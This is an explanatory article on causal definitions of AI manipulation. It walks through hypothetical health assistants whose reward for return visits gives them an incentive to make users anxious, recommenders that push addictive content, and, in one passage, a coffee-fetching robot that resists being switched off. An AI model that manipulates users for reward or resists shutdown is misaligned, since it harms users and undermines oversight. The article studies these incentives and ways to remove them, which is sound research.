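# Influence as a Means or a Foreseen Side Effect in Formal Definitions of AI Manipulation

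## What is the difference between influence used as a means and influence foreseen as a side effect?

Researchers speak of AI manipulation when an AI system changes what a person believes, feels or does other than through honest persuasion, but they have no agreed definition of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. One family of proposed definitions uses the mathematics of cause and effect. Under these definitions, a change in the person is a means if it helps the system reach its objective, and the influence can then count as intended. A change that the system predicts but that doesn't help it reach its objective is a foreseen side effect, which these definitions exclude however large it is.

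### One reply, three objectives

Suppose an assistant that answers health questions can give the same advice in two ways. A plain reply states what to do, and a vivid reply adds a description of what happens to people who ignore the advice. With the vivid reply, the share of users who recall the advice rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the share who are anxious afterwards rises from 0.2 to 0.5. All the anxious users return to the assistant and no one else does, so the share who return also rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

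The arithmetic also assumes that the vivid reply never lowers recall or anxiety for any user. Of every 100 users, then, 20 recall the advice only because the reply was vivid, and 30 are anxious only for that reason. Without this assumption, the vivid reply could have affected many more users with the same overall shares. It might frighten 50 users who would otherwise have been calm and reassure 20 who would otherwise have been anxious, and the net rise would still be 30.

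Now suppose three developers each build such an assistant, and the assistants differ only in their training reward. The recall assistant earns reward when a user recalls the advice. The return assistant earns reward when a user comes back. The mixed assistant earns reward for recall plus 0.2 times the reward for a return visit. Suppose also that all three have the same accurate model of their users, and that training has worked perfectly, so each assistant picks the reply with the higher expected reward.

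| Assistant | Objective (training reward) | Plain reply | Vivid reply | Gain from the vivid reply | Part of the gain that comes through anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall assistant | recall | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Return assistant | return visits | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mixed assistant | recall + 0.2 × return visits | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

All three choose the vivid reply and correctly predict that half of their users will be anxious afterwards. In each case, the reply makes the same 30 in every 100 users anxious. The three differ only in their objectives, which is why their entries in the last column of the table differ.

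The numbers are invented, but the setting is close to that of real products. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults by Yusen Zhai's team, which found that those who put health questions to generative AI had 52% greater odds of screening positive for anxiety. This is an association, and anxious people may well ask more health questions. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. It also says that it cares more about whether users got done what they came for than about clicks or time spent. Tracking return visits is very different from training a model on them. In the running example, though, return visits would be a misleading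 measure of usefulness, because the users who come back are the anxious ones.

### Means, side effects and accidents

A means is an effect that an agent brings about because it helps achieve the agent's objective. Anxiety is a means for the return assistant. It earns no reward by itself, but every extra return visit comes from a user whom the vivid reply made anxious. A foreseen side effect is an effect that the agent's model predicts but that contributes nothing to its objective, such as the anxiety that the recall assistant causes. An accident is an effect that the agent's model does not predict. "Foresee" here means only that the model the system uses to choose its reply contains the effect, and does not imply awareness.

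The standard examples involve human action. In Ward, MacDermott and colleagues' *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. The insurance money is his end and the fire is his means. Destroying the car does not benefit him, so it is a side effect, even though he knows it will happen.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example that, like that of the three assistants, keeps the act fixed and changes the agent's preferences. Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains 100 units of utility from Rufus's death and none from Sibella's, he intends to kill only Rufus. If he gains 50 units from each death,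 he intends to kill both. The bomb and the victims are the same in both versions, so evidence from the scene could not show whether Louis intended to kill Sibella.

An effect can be a means even if the agent does not welcome it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the corruption was a step in his plan. An effect can also be a means even if it is unlikely. An assassin who fires from very far away, expecting to miss, still kills on purpose if the shot hits. But on Ashton's account, the agent must have foreseen the effect as a possible result. Suppose that a fourth assistant is trained with recall as its reward and has a model of users that does not include anxiety. It picks the vivid reply for the same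 reason as the recall assistant, and its users become just as anxious, but their anxiety is an accident because the assistant did not foresee it.

An outcome can be an accident even if the agent wants it. Ward and colleagues retell an old case from philosophy about a man on his way to kill his uncle. He is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he did not drive into the pedestrian to bring that about.

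Whether an effect is a means or a side effect depends on the causal route as well as on the agent's objective and beliefs. In the trolley problem, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use to introduce their definitions, a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one man. The five survive because the trolley leaves the main track, and the man's death plays no part in saving them. In the loop variant, the side track rejoins the main track ahead of the five, and they survive only because the trolley hits the man and stops. The objective and the number of deaths are the same in both cases, but in the loop, hitting the man is the means of saving the five.

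The health assistant has its own version of the loop. If the vivid reply improved recall by frightening people, anxiety would be a means for the recall assistant too. The running example assumes instead that the vivid wording raises recall directly and that anxiety has no effect on memory. Anyone applying the distinction to a real product would have to find out whether that assumption holds, which depends on human memory as well as the product.

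The mixed assistant is difficult to classify. Anxiety contributes 0.06 to its objective, so anxiety is not a mere side effect. But the vivid reply would still score higher than the plain one on recall alone, 0.8 to 0.6, so it is hard to say that the assistant chooses the vivid reply *because* of the anxiety. The informal definition of a means leaves "because" vague. Formal tests of incentive and intention make it more precise, but they give conflicting results for this assistant.

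### The causal graph

The formal definitions all start from a causal model, which records what affects what. Its visible part is a graph. This one describes the mixed assistant:

```
           ┌──> recall ────────────────────┐
reply ─────┤                               ├──> utility
           └──> anxiety ──> return visit ──┘
```

An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. The reply is a decision variable, which the agent sets. Recall, anxiety and the return visit are chance variables, which the environment determines. Utility is the quantity the agent maximises, here the training reward. Deleting the arrow from the return visit to utility gives the recall assistant, and deleting the arrow from recall to utility gives the return assistant. In the recall assistant's graph, the reply can still affect anxiety,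 but no path leads from anxiety to utility.

The graph comes with an equation for each variable that the agent does not set. In the equation for a return visit, a user returns if and only if the user is anxious. Recall and anxiety depend on the reply and on the sort of person the user is, for example someone who would stay calm after either reply. The model represents such differences as background variables and takes their probabilities as given. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the graph, equations and probabilities together a structural causal influence model. Their own example resembles the health assistant. A system recommends posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks, which are the utility. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not posts that polarise the user into clicking more predictably.

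The equations can be used to work out the effects of an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides whatever normally determines it. If a nurse telephones every user after the vivid reply and calms them all down, anxiety falls to zero and so do return visits, while recall stays at 0.8. If the company instead pays every user to come back, return visits rise to 1 but anxiety stays at 0.5, because no arrow runs from the return visit back to anxiety. In the ordinary data, anxiety and return visits are perfectly correlated, and that correlation cannot show which causes the other. *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, makes the same point with a garden, where turning on the sprinkler today makes the grass greener tomorrow but greening the grass tomorrow has no effect on the sprinkler today.

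Counterfactual questions go a step further, because they concern a particular case that has already happened. For example, we can ask whether a user who became anxious after the vivid reply would have been calm after the plain one. Of the 50 in every 100 users who are anxious after the vivid reply, 20 would have been anxious anyway and 30 would have been calm, so the probability is 30/50, or 0.6. This figure is exact because we assume that the vivid reply never calms anyone.

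### Four features of manipulation

The use of influence as a means is one of several elements of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Carroll and colleagues informally define an incentive as existing when a behaviour increases the reward a system receives during training. In the running example, making users anxious increases reward only if return visits count towards it. A system may not act on an incentive because it lacks data or capacity, or because training settled on another solution, so they add intent to cover the systems that reliably do. They ascribe intent when a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they say this is not a claim about machine minds. The intent requirement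 is meant to exclude flukes. A system that tries random actions during training may hit on a covert and harmful one that increases its reward, and it seems wrong to call a single such episode manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is attempting to change them. In their view, influence that someone knows about and meaningfully accepts is persuasion, and influence that someone knows about but does not accept is coercion. Harm is the most contested of the four. One account they discuss judges harm by whether the person would have been better off had the system not acted, which requires deciding what to compare and how to weigh it. In the running example, the vivid reply makes 30 users in 100 anxious and helps 20 in 100 remember advice they would otherwise have forgotten. Whether that is harm on balance depends on how much the advice is worth.

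Harm cannot distinguish the recall assistant from the return assistant, because both leave the same users in the same state. Covertness barely distinguishes them either. A user who knows nothing about either reward is equally uninformed about both, and the only other thing the return assistant conceals is its purpose, which is a matter of intent. The difference between means and side effect lies in incentives and intent, which the rest of the discussion covers.

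Recent definitions of manipulation still refer to purpose in some way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal" without their full awareness. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026), which tests language models for manipulation over several turns of conversation, uses a definition from Carroll and colleagues in which the influence serves "the manipulator's predefined goals". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. On a natural reading, the anxiety that the recall assistant causes is not manipulation under any of these definitions.

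Influence used as a means is not always manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object to a proposal by some researchers to count all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, because it would include systems whose whole value lies in influencing people. Their example is a tutoring system that learns in what order to set maths exercises. Its reward depends on changing what students believe about mathematics, it would be useless if it did not pursue that change, and students can knowingly ask for that change. The recall assistant likewise earns its reward by influencing people, since recall is a state of the user's mind, and few would complain about that part of what it does.

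## How do causal definitions decide whether influence is a means?

Some causal definitions depend on the incentives in a task, that is, whether an agent that performs the task as well as possible would gain or lose by influencing the person. Others depend on the intention behind a choice, that is, whether a particular agent chose a particular action in order to influence the person. Both kinds of definition separate the recall assistant from the return assistant, but they can give different results when a task has several equally good solutions or when the agent's model of its users is wrong.

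### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining that the agent could make its decision twice, once for its effect on a variable X and once for its effect on everything else. The task creates this incentive on X if the choice made for X alone would affect the agent's expected utility.

For the health assistants, let X be anxiety. Suppose users read the vivid reply and recall the advice as usual, but are only as anxious as the plain reply would have left them. The return assistant's expected reward falls from 0.50 to 0.20, so it has an instrumental control incentive on anxiety. The mixed assistant's expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.84, so it has one too. The recall assistant's expected reward stays at 0.80, so it has none.

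In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some alternative decision d,

```
E_π*[ U(X_d) | pa ]  ≠  E_π*[ U | pa ]      for every optimal policy π*
```

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's decision for anything it might observe beforehand, and an optimal policy π* maximises expected utility U. Here *pa* is what the agent has observed, which is nothing in the running example. X_d is the value that X would take if the agent decided d. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value and everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. Statisticians call the gap between the two sides a natural indirect effect.

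X_d is in the formula because an agent can only use what it can affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, contrast this with an older concept, which depended only on whether an agent would benefit from setting X at will. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so. The return assistant would similarly gain if its users had been worried before they asked their question, but no reply can change how they felt beforehand.

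The causal graph alone can often rule out an incentive. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through X to utility. The two sides of the formula are equal if no path leads from the decision to X, because the decision cannot change X, or if no path leads from X to utility, because changing X cannot change utility. In the recall assistant's graph, no path leads from anxiety to utility, so we can exclude the incentive without knowing any of the numbers.

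The presence of a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for any graph with such a path, some set of equations produces the incentive. In their proof, each variable on the path copies the one before it, so the agent's decision passes unchanged through X to utility. Other equations for the same graph may not produce the incentive. Suppose anxiety brought some users back to the return assistant and drove an equal number away. The average number of return visits would not change, so the assistant would have no instrumental control incentive on anxiety despite the path. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

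The formula requires the two sides to differ, but it does not require the agent to benefit from its influence. For example, suppose a cautious assistant's training reward is recall minus 0.2 times anxiety. The plain reply gives a reward of 0.56 and the vivid reply gives 0.70, so this assistant also chooses the vivid reply. If the vivid reply left anxiety at its plain-reply level, the reward would be 0.76. The reward depends on how the reply affects anxiety, so the task creates an instrumental control incentive on anxiety. Yet anxiety lowers the reward, and the assistant chooses the vivid reply in spite of that effect. An instrumental control incentive therefore identifies a variable that the agent has reason to manage, while the sign of the difference shows whether the agent would benefit from more of it or less.

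### Impact incentives

Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects deliberately. Every optimal policy might change X in the same way, and there would still be no instrumental control incentive on X if it had no bearing on utility. To cover such cases, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive. There is an impact incentive on X if

```
E[ δ( X under π , X under π′ ) ]  >  c      for every optimal policy π
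```

Here π′ is a baseline policy that the analyst chooses, δ measures the distance between two values of X, and c is a threshold. Suppose the baseline is the plain reply, and the distance is 1 for a user who is anxious after one reply and calm after the other, and 0 for anyone else. The vivid reply changes the state of 30 users in 100, so the expected distance is 0.3. If the threshold is 0.1, all three original assistants have an impact incentive on anxiety.

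The graphical criterion is correspondingly looser. X and utility must both be downstream of the decision, but they can be on different branches, as anxiety and recall are for the recall assistant. Utility must be downstream because otherwise every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal. In Carey's example, a recommender system's persuasive videos are also the ones users would prefer to click on before their preferences changed, so the system changes users' preferences but gains nothing from the change.

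An impact incentive and an instrumental control incentive can each occur without the other. Suppose the cautious assistant's developer raises the penalty on anxiety from 0.2 to 1. The assistant now gets a reward of 0.4 for the plain reply and 0.3 for the vivid one, so it chooses the plain reply. It therefore has no impact on anxiety relative to a plain-reply baseline. But its reward would fall to 0.1 if anxiety took its vivid-reply value, so it still has an instrumental control incentive on anxiety. Carey points out that this happens whenever designers add a penalty for changing a variable that the system would otherwise have changed, because the agent then has a reason to keep that variable near its baseline.

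The impact incentive also depends on the choice of baseline and distance, which the instrumental control incentive doesn't require. With the vivid reply as the baseline, none of the three original assistants has any impact on anxiety. The distance compares the same user after two different replies, so it depends on how the effects are spread across users. If the same net rise in anxiety came from frightening 50 users in 100 and calming 20, the distance would be 0.7. No experiment can observe the same user in both conditions. Carey suggests instead comparing the distribution of X under the two policies, which an experiment can measure.

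### Rewarding predicted clicks

The path criterion implies that designers can remove an unwanted incentive by breaking the path. Everitt and colleagues apply this to their recommender, which might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong feelings, because more emotional users may be easier to predict. As Carey, Langlois and colleagues observe, designers can do little about the effect of posts on opinions, but they can change the reward. They propose to reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. The system then can't increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that the user would like.

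We can redesign the return assistant in the same way, by rewarding the return visits that a model predicts from each user's state before they read the reply. In the running example only anxious users return, and no reply can change how anxious they were beforehand. Both replies therefore earn the same reward, and the assistant has no reason to prefer the vivid one. Under the same redesign, the mixed assistant still chooses the vivid reply because it gains 0.20 from recall. The same 30 users in 100 become anxious, but their anxiety is now a side effect. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* makes this point about the recommender. The redesigned graph still has the arrow from posts to opinions, so the system may still influence opinions as a side effect.

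The effect of rewarding predictions depends on what they contain. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including changes of opinion caused by earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if users saw it on its own. Suppose the health company skips this step and trains its model on ordinary usage records. The model will learn that half of users return after a vivid reply and a fifth after a plain one. An assistant rewarded according to that prediction will make exactly the same choices as the original return assistant. But its graph will no longer show an incentive to influence anxiety, because an arrow runs directly from the reply to the predicted return visit, bypassing anxiety.

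Carey describes a similar problem with Q-learning, a common training method. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model it as maximising actual reward, the future state of its environment lies on the path from action to utility, and there can be an instrumental control incentive on that state. We can equally model the part that picks the action as maximising the *estimate*, which is a function of the present situation and the action. The future state is then a side effect. Both models describe the same physical system, and Carey notes that its harmful effects may be just as finely tuned to its objective under either one. Carey offers no general rule for choosing between such models. Anyone who claims that a system has no incentive to influence its users should therefore be able to explain how its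 utility is calculated.

Proxies are a further difficulty. According to Carey, Langlois and colleagues, the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can stand in for it. Suppose vivid wording also makes people feel that their problem is urgent, and the people who feel this are the same ones it makes anxious. If a company rewards urgency and ignores anxiety, its assistant will have no instrumental control incentive on anxiety, but it will still favour whichever reply makes the most people anxious.

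### The guarantee test

Definitions of intention start from what an agent actually chose and what it believed. Under their test, an outcome was a reason for the choice if guaranteeing that outcome would have made an alternative at least as good. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. The garage is worth £4,000 to him and the insurer will pay £10,000, so the fire gains him £6,000, while leaving the garage alone gains him nothing. If the insurer were certain to pay whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would gain him £10,000, which is more than he gains by burning it, so the payment was a reason for the fire. If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed whatever he did, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing and he would still prefer the fire, so the car's destruction was not a reason for it.

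Under the guarantee test, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be as good for the agent were that outcome certain to occur anyway. The test also identifies intended intermediate steps. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee and which resists attempts to switch it off before it has done so. If the robot were certain to stay on, it would not need to resist, so it intends to stay on as well as to fetch the coffee.

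Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used a test of this kind in 2018 to define an intention to influence a *variable*. Ward and colleagues consider this too coarse. It implies that a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who would otherwise certainly die intends to influence whether the patient lives, but it doesn't capture that the surgeon intends survival and not death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define an intention to bring about a particular outcome. As Ward and colleagues summarise it, the agent must intend to influence the variable, the outcome must be possible under the agent's policy, and no other possible outcome can be better for the agent.

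Ward and colleagues object to that last condition, using the example of a recommender that earns a utility of 1 if the user watches. Each user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender knows which. It can also show addictive content, which everyone watches. It can therefore earn the maximum utility either by showing users what they prefer or by showing them all addictive content. Suppose it shows them all addictive content. If users were certain to watch anyway, any other policy would earn the same utility, so the recommender intends to make them watch.

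Now suppose some users fall asleep with the app still running, and that this earns the recommender more than any other outcome, though it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition wrongly counts "watch" as intended when users fall asleep, because that is the best outcome available. It also fails to count "watch" as intended when addictive content succeeds in making someone watch.

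### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues' own definition applies the guarantee test to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set Y for which

```
E_π[ U ]  ≤  E_π̂[ U with Y held at its values under π ]
```

and no smaller set would do. The left-hand side is the expected utility of what the agent did. The right-hand side is the expected utility of an alternative policy π̂, with the outcomes in Y guaranteed. The causal model behind both sides represents the agent's beliefs, which may be false.

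The alternative must come from a list of reference policies that the agent could have followed, and whether the influence counts as intended can depend on that list. For the recommender that shows addictive content, one alternative is to show everyone comedy. That policy scores 0.5, and it would score 1 if users were certain to watch. Another alternative is to show people what they prefer. That policy already scores 1, so the addictive content has no advantage over it, and no intention can be inferred from the comparison. Carey restates the definition with an explicit requirement that the alternative score strictly less than the agent's own policy.

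The definition includes the set Y because agents often have several reasons for an action. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these benefits alone would persuade her to give. Suppose each is worth £100 to her and the donation costs £150, so giving leaves her £150 better off. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping her money would be worth £100 and she would still give, but with two guaranteed it would be worth £200 and she would not. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, so she intends all three.

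The requirement that no smaller set would do excludes side effects. The charity also signs Alice up to its newsletter, which she does not care about. If two of the benefits and the newsletter were guaranteed, she would again keep her money, but she would also do so if only the two benefits were guaranteed. Similarly, guaranteeing both the insurance payment and the wrecked car would remove Bob's reason for the fire, but guaranteeing the payment alone would be enough.

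Ward and colleagues apply the same requirement to settings, which are complete assignments of the background variables. In the running example, a setting fixes what sort of person the user is. Guaranteeing anxiety changes nothing for the 20 users in 100 who would be anxious after either reply, so the smallest set of settings leaves them out. The return assistant therefore intends only the anxiety of the 30 whom the vivid reply makes anxious. Likewise, the recommender does not intend the sleeping users' watching, because they would have "watched" whatever it showed.

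Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, so that some other decision would have prevented it. They also prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. The graph must contain a directed path from the decision through the outcome variable to utility, and for any graph with such a path, some equations and some policy produce the intention. They also give a second version of the definition, which can be used to infer intention from how a system's behaviour changes.

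### When incentive and intention come apart

Although intention and instrumental control incentives share a graphical criterion, they can lead to different verdicts on the same case. Suppose we add a variable for craving to the recommender's model, so that addictive content makes people watch by making them crave more. A recommender that shows everyone addictive content intends the craving, at least in comparison with showing everyone comedy, because users would watch the comedy too if the craving were guaranteed. But the task creates no instrumental control incentive on craving, because that would require *every* optimal policy to depend on it. Showing people what they prefer is also optimal and does not use craving, so the intention comes from the particular policy the system adopted.

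Without the craving variable, the definition cannot distinguish a recommender that shows addictive content from one that shows people what they prefer, because both intend people to watch. We object to how the addictive recommender gets people to watch, and the definition can capture that only if the model includes that causal path.

An incentive can also exist without an intention. Suppose a version of the return assistant has learned that vivid wording brings people back, but its model has no variable for anxiety. In the real environment, all the extra return visits come from anxious users, so the task creates an instrumental control incentive on anxiety. But the assistant cannot intend the anxiety, because intention depends on its own model. The penalty also gives the cautious assistant from earlier an instrumental control incentive on anxiety. That assistant does not intend the anxiety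 either, because when anxiety is held at its vivid-reply level, the plain reply scores only 0.50 against the vivid reply's 0.70.

### The test applied to the three assistants

The recall, return and mixed assistants can choose only between the vivid reply and the plain one. The table shows what the plain reply would score if anxiety, recall or both were guaranteed to take the values they have after the vivid reply. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that, when fixed this way, makes the plain reply score as well as the vivid one.

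| Assistant | Vivid reply | Plain reply, anxiety held | Plain reply, recall held | Plain reply, both held | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall assistant | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | recall |
| Return assistant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | anxiety |
| Mixed assistant | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | recall and anxiety |

If its users were going to be anxious anyway, the recall assistant would still prefer the vivid reply, by 0.80 to 0.60, so it does not intend their anxiety. In the same case, both replies would earn the return assistant 0.50, so it would gain nothing from the vivid one. It therefore intends the anxiety, and it also intends the return visits that follow.

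For the mixed assistant, guaranteeing anxiety alone brings the plain reply to 0.70 and guaranteeing recall alone brings it to 0.84, but neither is enough. Guaranteeing both brings it to 0.90, so the smallest sufficient set contains both, and the assistant intends the anxiety as well as the recall.

Holding an outcome at its vivid-reply level, as in the table, tests for what Carey calls additive intent. Carey also proposes a reverse test, for subtractive intent, which keeps the vivid reply and moves outcomes back to their plain-reply level until the vivid reply does no better than the plain one. For the mixed assistant, the plain reply earns 0.64. The vivid reply would earn 0.84 with only anxiety moved back, 0.70 with only recall moved back, and 0.64 with both moved back, so the smallest set again contains both.

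### A welcome by-product

One could object to the verdict on the mixed assistant. Recall alone would have led the assistant to choose the vivid reply. The return visits caused by anxiety add to the reward but do not change what the assistant does. One might therefore call the anxiety a by-product and reserve the word "intended" for effects that determine the choice.

But recall does not decide the choice either. If we remove recall from the objective and keep the return visits, the vivid reply still wins, by 0.10 to 0.04. That proposal excludes anxiety because recall would have been enough, so it must also exclude recall, and the assistant would then have chosen the vivid reply without intending anything. Everitt and colleagues mention an older definition of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others, which hypothetically deletes variables from the graph and counts only those that determine the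 agent's behaviour. Deleting one variable at a time would lead to the same result here.

Alice's case supports Ward and colleagues too. With the numbers above, she would still donate without the tax deduction, because the other two benefits are worth £200 to her and the donation costs £150. But most people would say the deduction was one of her reasons.

The by-product also matters once the assistant has more options. Suppose it could send a checklist that 85 users in 100 would recall and that would leave only 20 anxious. The checklist is better than the vivid reply on both counts, but the mixed assistant earns 0.89 from the checklist and 0.90 from the vivid reply, so it still sends the vivid one. The anxiety seemed to make no difference in the comparison with the plain reply, but it is the whole reason for this choice. If anxiety were guaranteed, the checklist would earn 0.95. Someone who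 had classified the anxiety as a by-product would have had little basis for predicting this choice.

A weakness of the definition is that it ignores how much each effect contributes. Recall seems to be the mixed assistant's main reason for the vivid reply and anxiety a minor one, because recall contributes 0.20 to the gain from that reply and anxiety 0.06. But the definition would still count the anxiety as intended if return visits had a weight of 0.001 in the reward instead of 0.2. The same is true for any positive weight, because guaranteeing recall alone would still leave the plain reply with a slightly lower reward than the vivid one.

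A small penalty can reverse the test's result. Suppose the developer deducts 0.08 from the reward for a vivid reply because it is longer, so the vivid reply now earns 0.82. With recall guaranteed, the plain reply earns more, at 0.84. In Carey's version of the test, which holds whole variables fixed, recall is therefore enough by itself, and the anxiety no longer counts as intended. Yet the anxiety still contributes 0.06 to the reward, and just as many users are anxious.

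For these reasons, a yes-or-no verdict on a case like the mixed assistant is not very informative without the size of the contribution. Counting the anxiety as intended makes sense for predicting what the assistant will do when its options change, as the checklist illustrates, but makes less sense for explaining why these particular users are anxious. If the developer stopped rewarding return visits and the assistant could choose only between the plain and vivid replies, the vivid reply would still make 30 in every 100 users anxious.

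## Which definitions and laws also count foreseen side effects?

Under the causal definitions of intention, the recall assistant does not intend the anxiety it foresees. Criminal law can treat foreseen effects more strictly. Some philosophers think that people can manipulate others without aiming at whatever is wrong with the influence. The European Union's AI Act can apply to an AI system because of its effects, whatever anyone intended.

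### Oblique intent

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) borrows a case from the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. A plane's owner puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner does not want to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Their deaths are a side effect, yet English law can treat them as murder. Lawyers say the owner has oblique intent to kill, unlike direct intent, which covers only ends and the means to them.

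Judges in England and Wales tell juries that they may find such an intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that the defendant realised this. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adapted, has a similar category, acting "knowingly", for people who are aware that a result is practically certain. Ashton describes a proposed exception for people whose purpose is to prevent the harm in question. For example, a father who throws his child out of a burning house may know that the fall will cause serious injuries, but he does it to save the child from something worse.

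If direct intent were always necessary, anyone accused of a crime could claim to have been aiming at something else. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue more generally that courts infer intent, and sometimes impute it, to allocate blame and manage risk, and that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. They conclude that the law can apply the concept to systems that have no minds.

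Ashton thinks oblique intent is especially important for algorithms because a system that pursues one objective without common sense is more likely to do something criminal as a side effect than as its goal. Oblique intent should also be easier to establish, because a court would not have to determine the algorithm's goal.

Ashton's basic definition of direct intent for algorithms, as summarised by Carroll and colleagues, has four conditions: the system could have acted differently, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The return assistant meets all four for the user's anxiety. It could have sent the plain reply, it can tell from a return visit that the user is anxious, it predicts the anxiety, and it earns reward from it. The recall assistant fails the last condition because it gains nothing from the anxiety.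 Oblique intent replaces that condition with a requirement of near-certainty.

### The bomb in a causal model

In Ashton's model of the bomb case, the insurance payment is worth 100 to the owner, an afternoon's shopping is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths have some negative value. If that value is −10, planting the bomb is worth 90. The owner would go shopping instead if the payment were guaranteed, because shopping would then be worth 101, but would still plant the bomb if the deaths were guaranteed, because shopping would then be worth −9. As with Bob's garage fire, the guarantee test therefore implies that the owner intends the payment but not the deaths. The older definition by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gives the same result, because the owner would make the same choice if the passengers could not die.

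Ashton therefore adds a separate definition. An agent that intends some outcome also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these conditions holds:

```
P( side effect | action )  >  C

P( side effect | action, intended outcome )  >  C
```

The probabilities come from the agent's own model, and C is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 that Ashton leaves open. The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably survive, so the first condition fails. But if the owner collects the insurance, the passengers will certainly have died, so the second condition holds. Without it, people could avoid a finding of oblique intent by choosing methods that seldom work.

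Neither condition refers to the agent's utility function or compares the action with an alternative. The lack of a comparison produces some odd results. Ashton notes that the owner also obliquely intends not to go shopping. Similarly, if a question concerns a diagnosis so frightening that every user will be anxious whichever reply the assistant gives, the formula would count their anxiety as obliquely intended in either case. One remedy would be to require, as Ward and colleagues' definition of direct intent does, that some other action would have prevented the effect.

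### How certain is the anxiety?

For a single user of the recall assistant, anxiety is far from certain. Its probability after the vivid reply is 0.5, and the probability that the reply causes it is only 0.3. The second condition covers only users who recall the advice, because the assistant intends recall. The running example does not specify how recall and anxiety overlap, but if 80 users in 100 recall the advice and 50 are anxious, then between 30 and 50 users must recall the advice and be anxious. The probability that a user who recalls the advice is anxious is therefore between 0.375 and 0.625, well below practical certainty.

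The answer changes when many users receive the vivid reply. If they respond independently, the reply has a 97% chance of making at least one user anxious in a group of 10, and a more than 99.9% chance of making at least 250 anxious in a group of 1,000.

Whether the recall assistant obliquely intends anxiety thus depends on whether the outcome is "this user becomes anxious" or "hundreds of users become anxious". Ashton's definition permits either description, but one version of it applies to a policy instead of a single action. That version favours the second description, because a policy covers everyone who will receive the reply. Similarly, a developer who launches the assistant makes one decision that will almost certainly make hundreds of users anxious.

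Better information about individual users would also change the answer. Suppose the recall assistant can tell from users' questions which 30 in every 100 would become anxious only because of the vivid reply, and it sends them that reply anyway. Anxiety is then practically certain for each of these users, so the assistant obliquely intends it in each case, even though it harms no more people than before.

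A system that makes no predictions is harder to assess. Ashton points out that some algorithms learn by trial and error without explicitly predicting the results of their actions. Oblique intent depends on what the agent itself foresees, so it would not cover anxiety that such a system caused without predicting it.

A definition of manipulation that counts oblique intent also risks including too much. A news recommender is practically certain to change what its readers believe, but that alone does not make it manipulative. A similar problem arises in criminal law with surgeons, who knowingly injure patients to save them. Ashton notes that the law relies on separate doctrines to excuse them. The definition of manipulation would likewise need another condition, such as harm or covertness, to exclude ordinary influence.

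### Recklessness and carelessness

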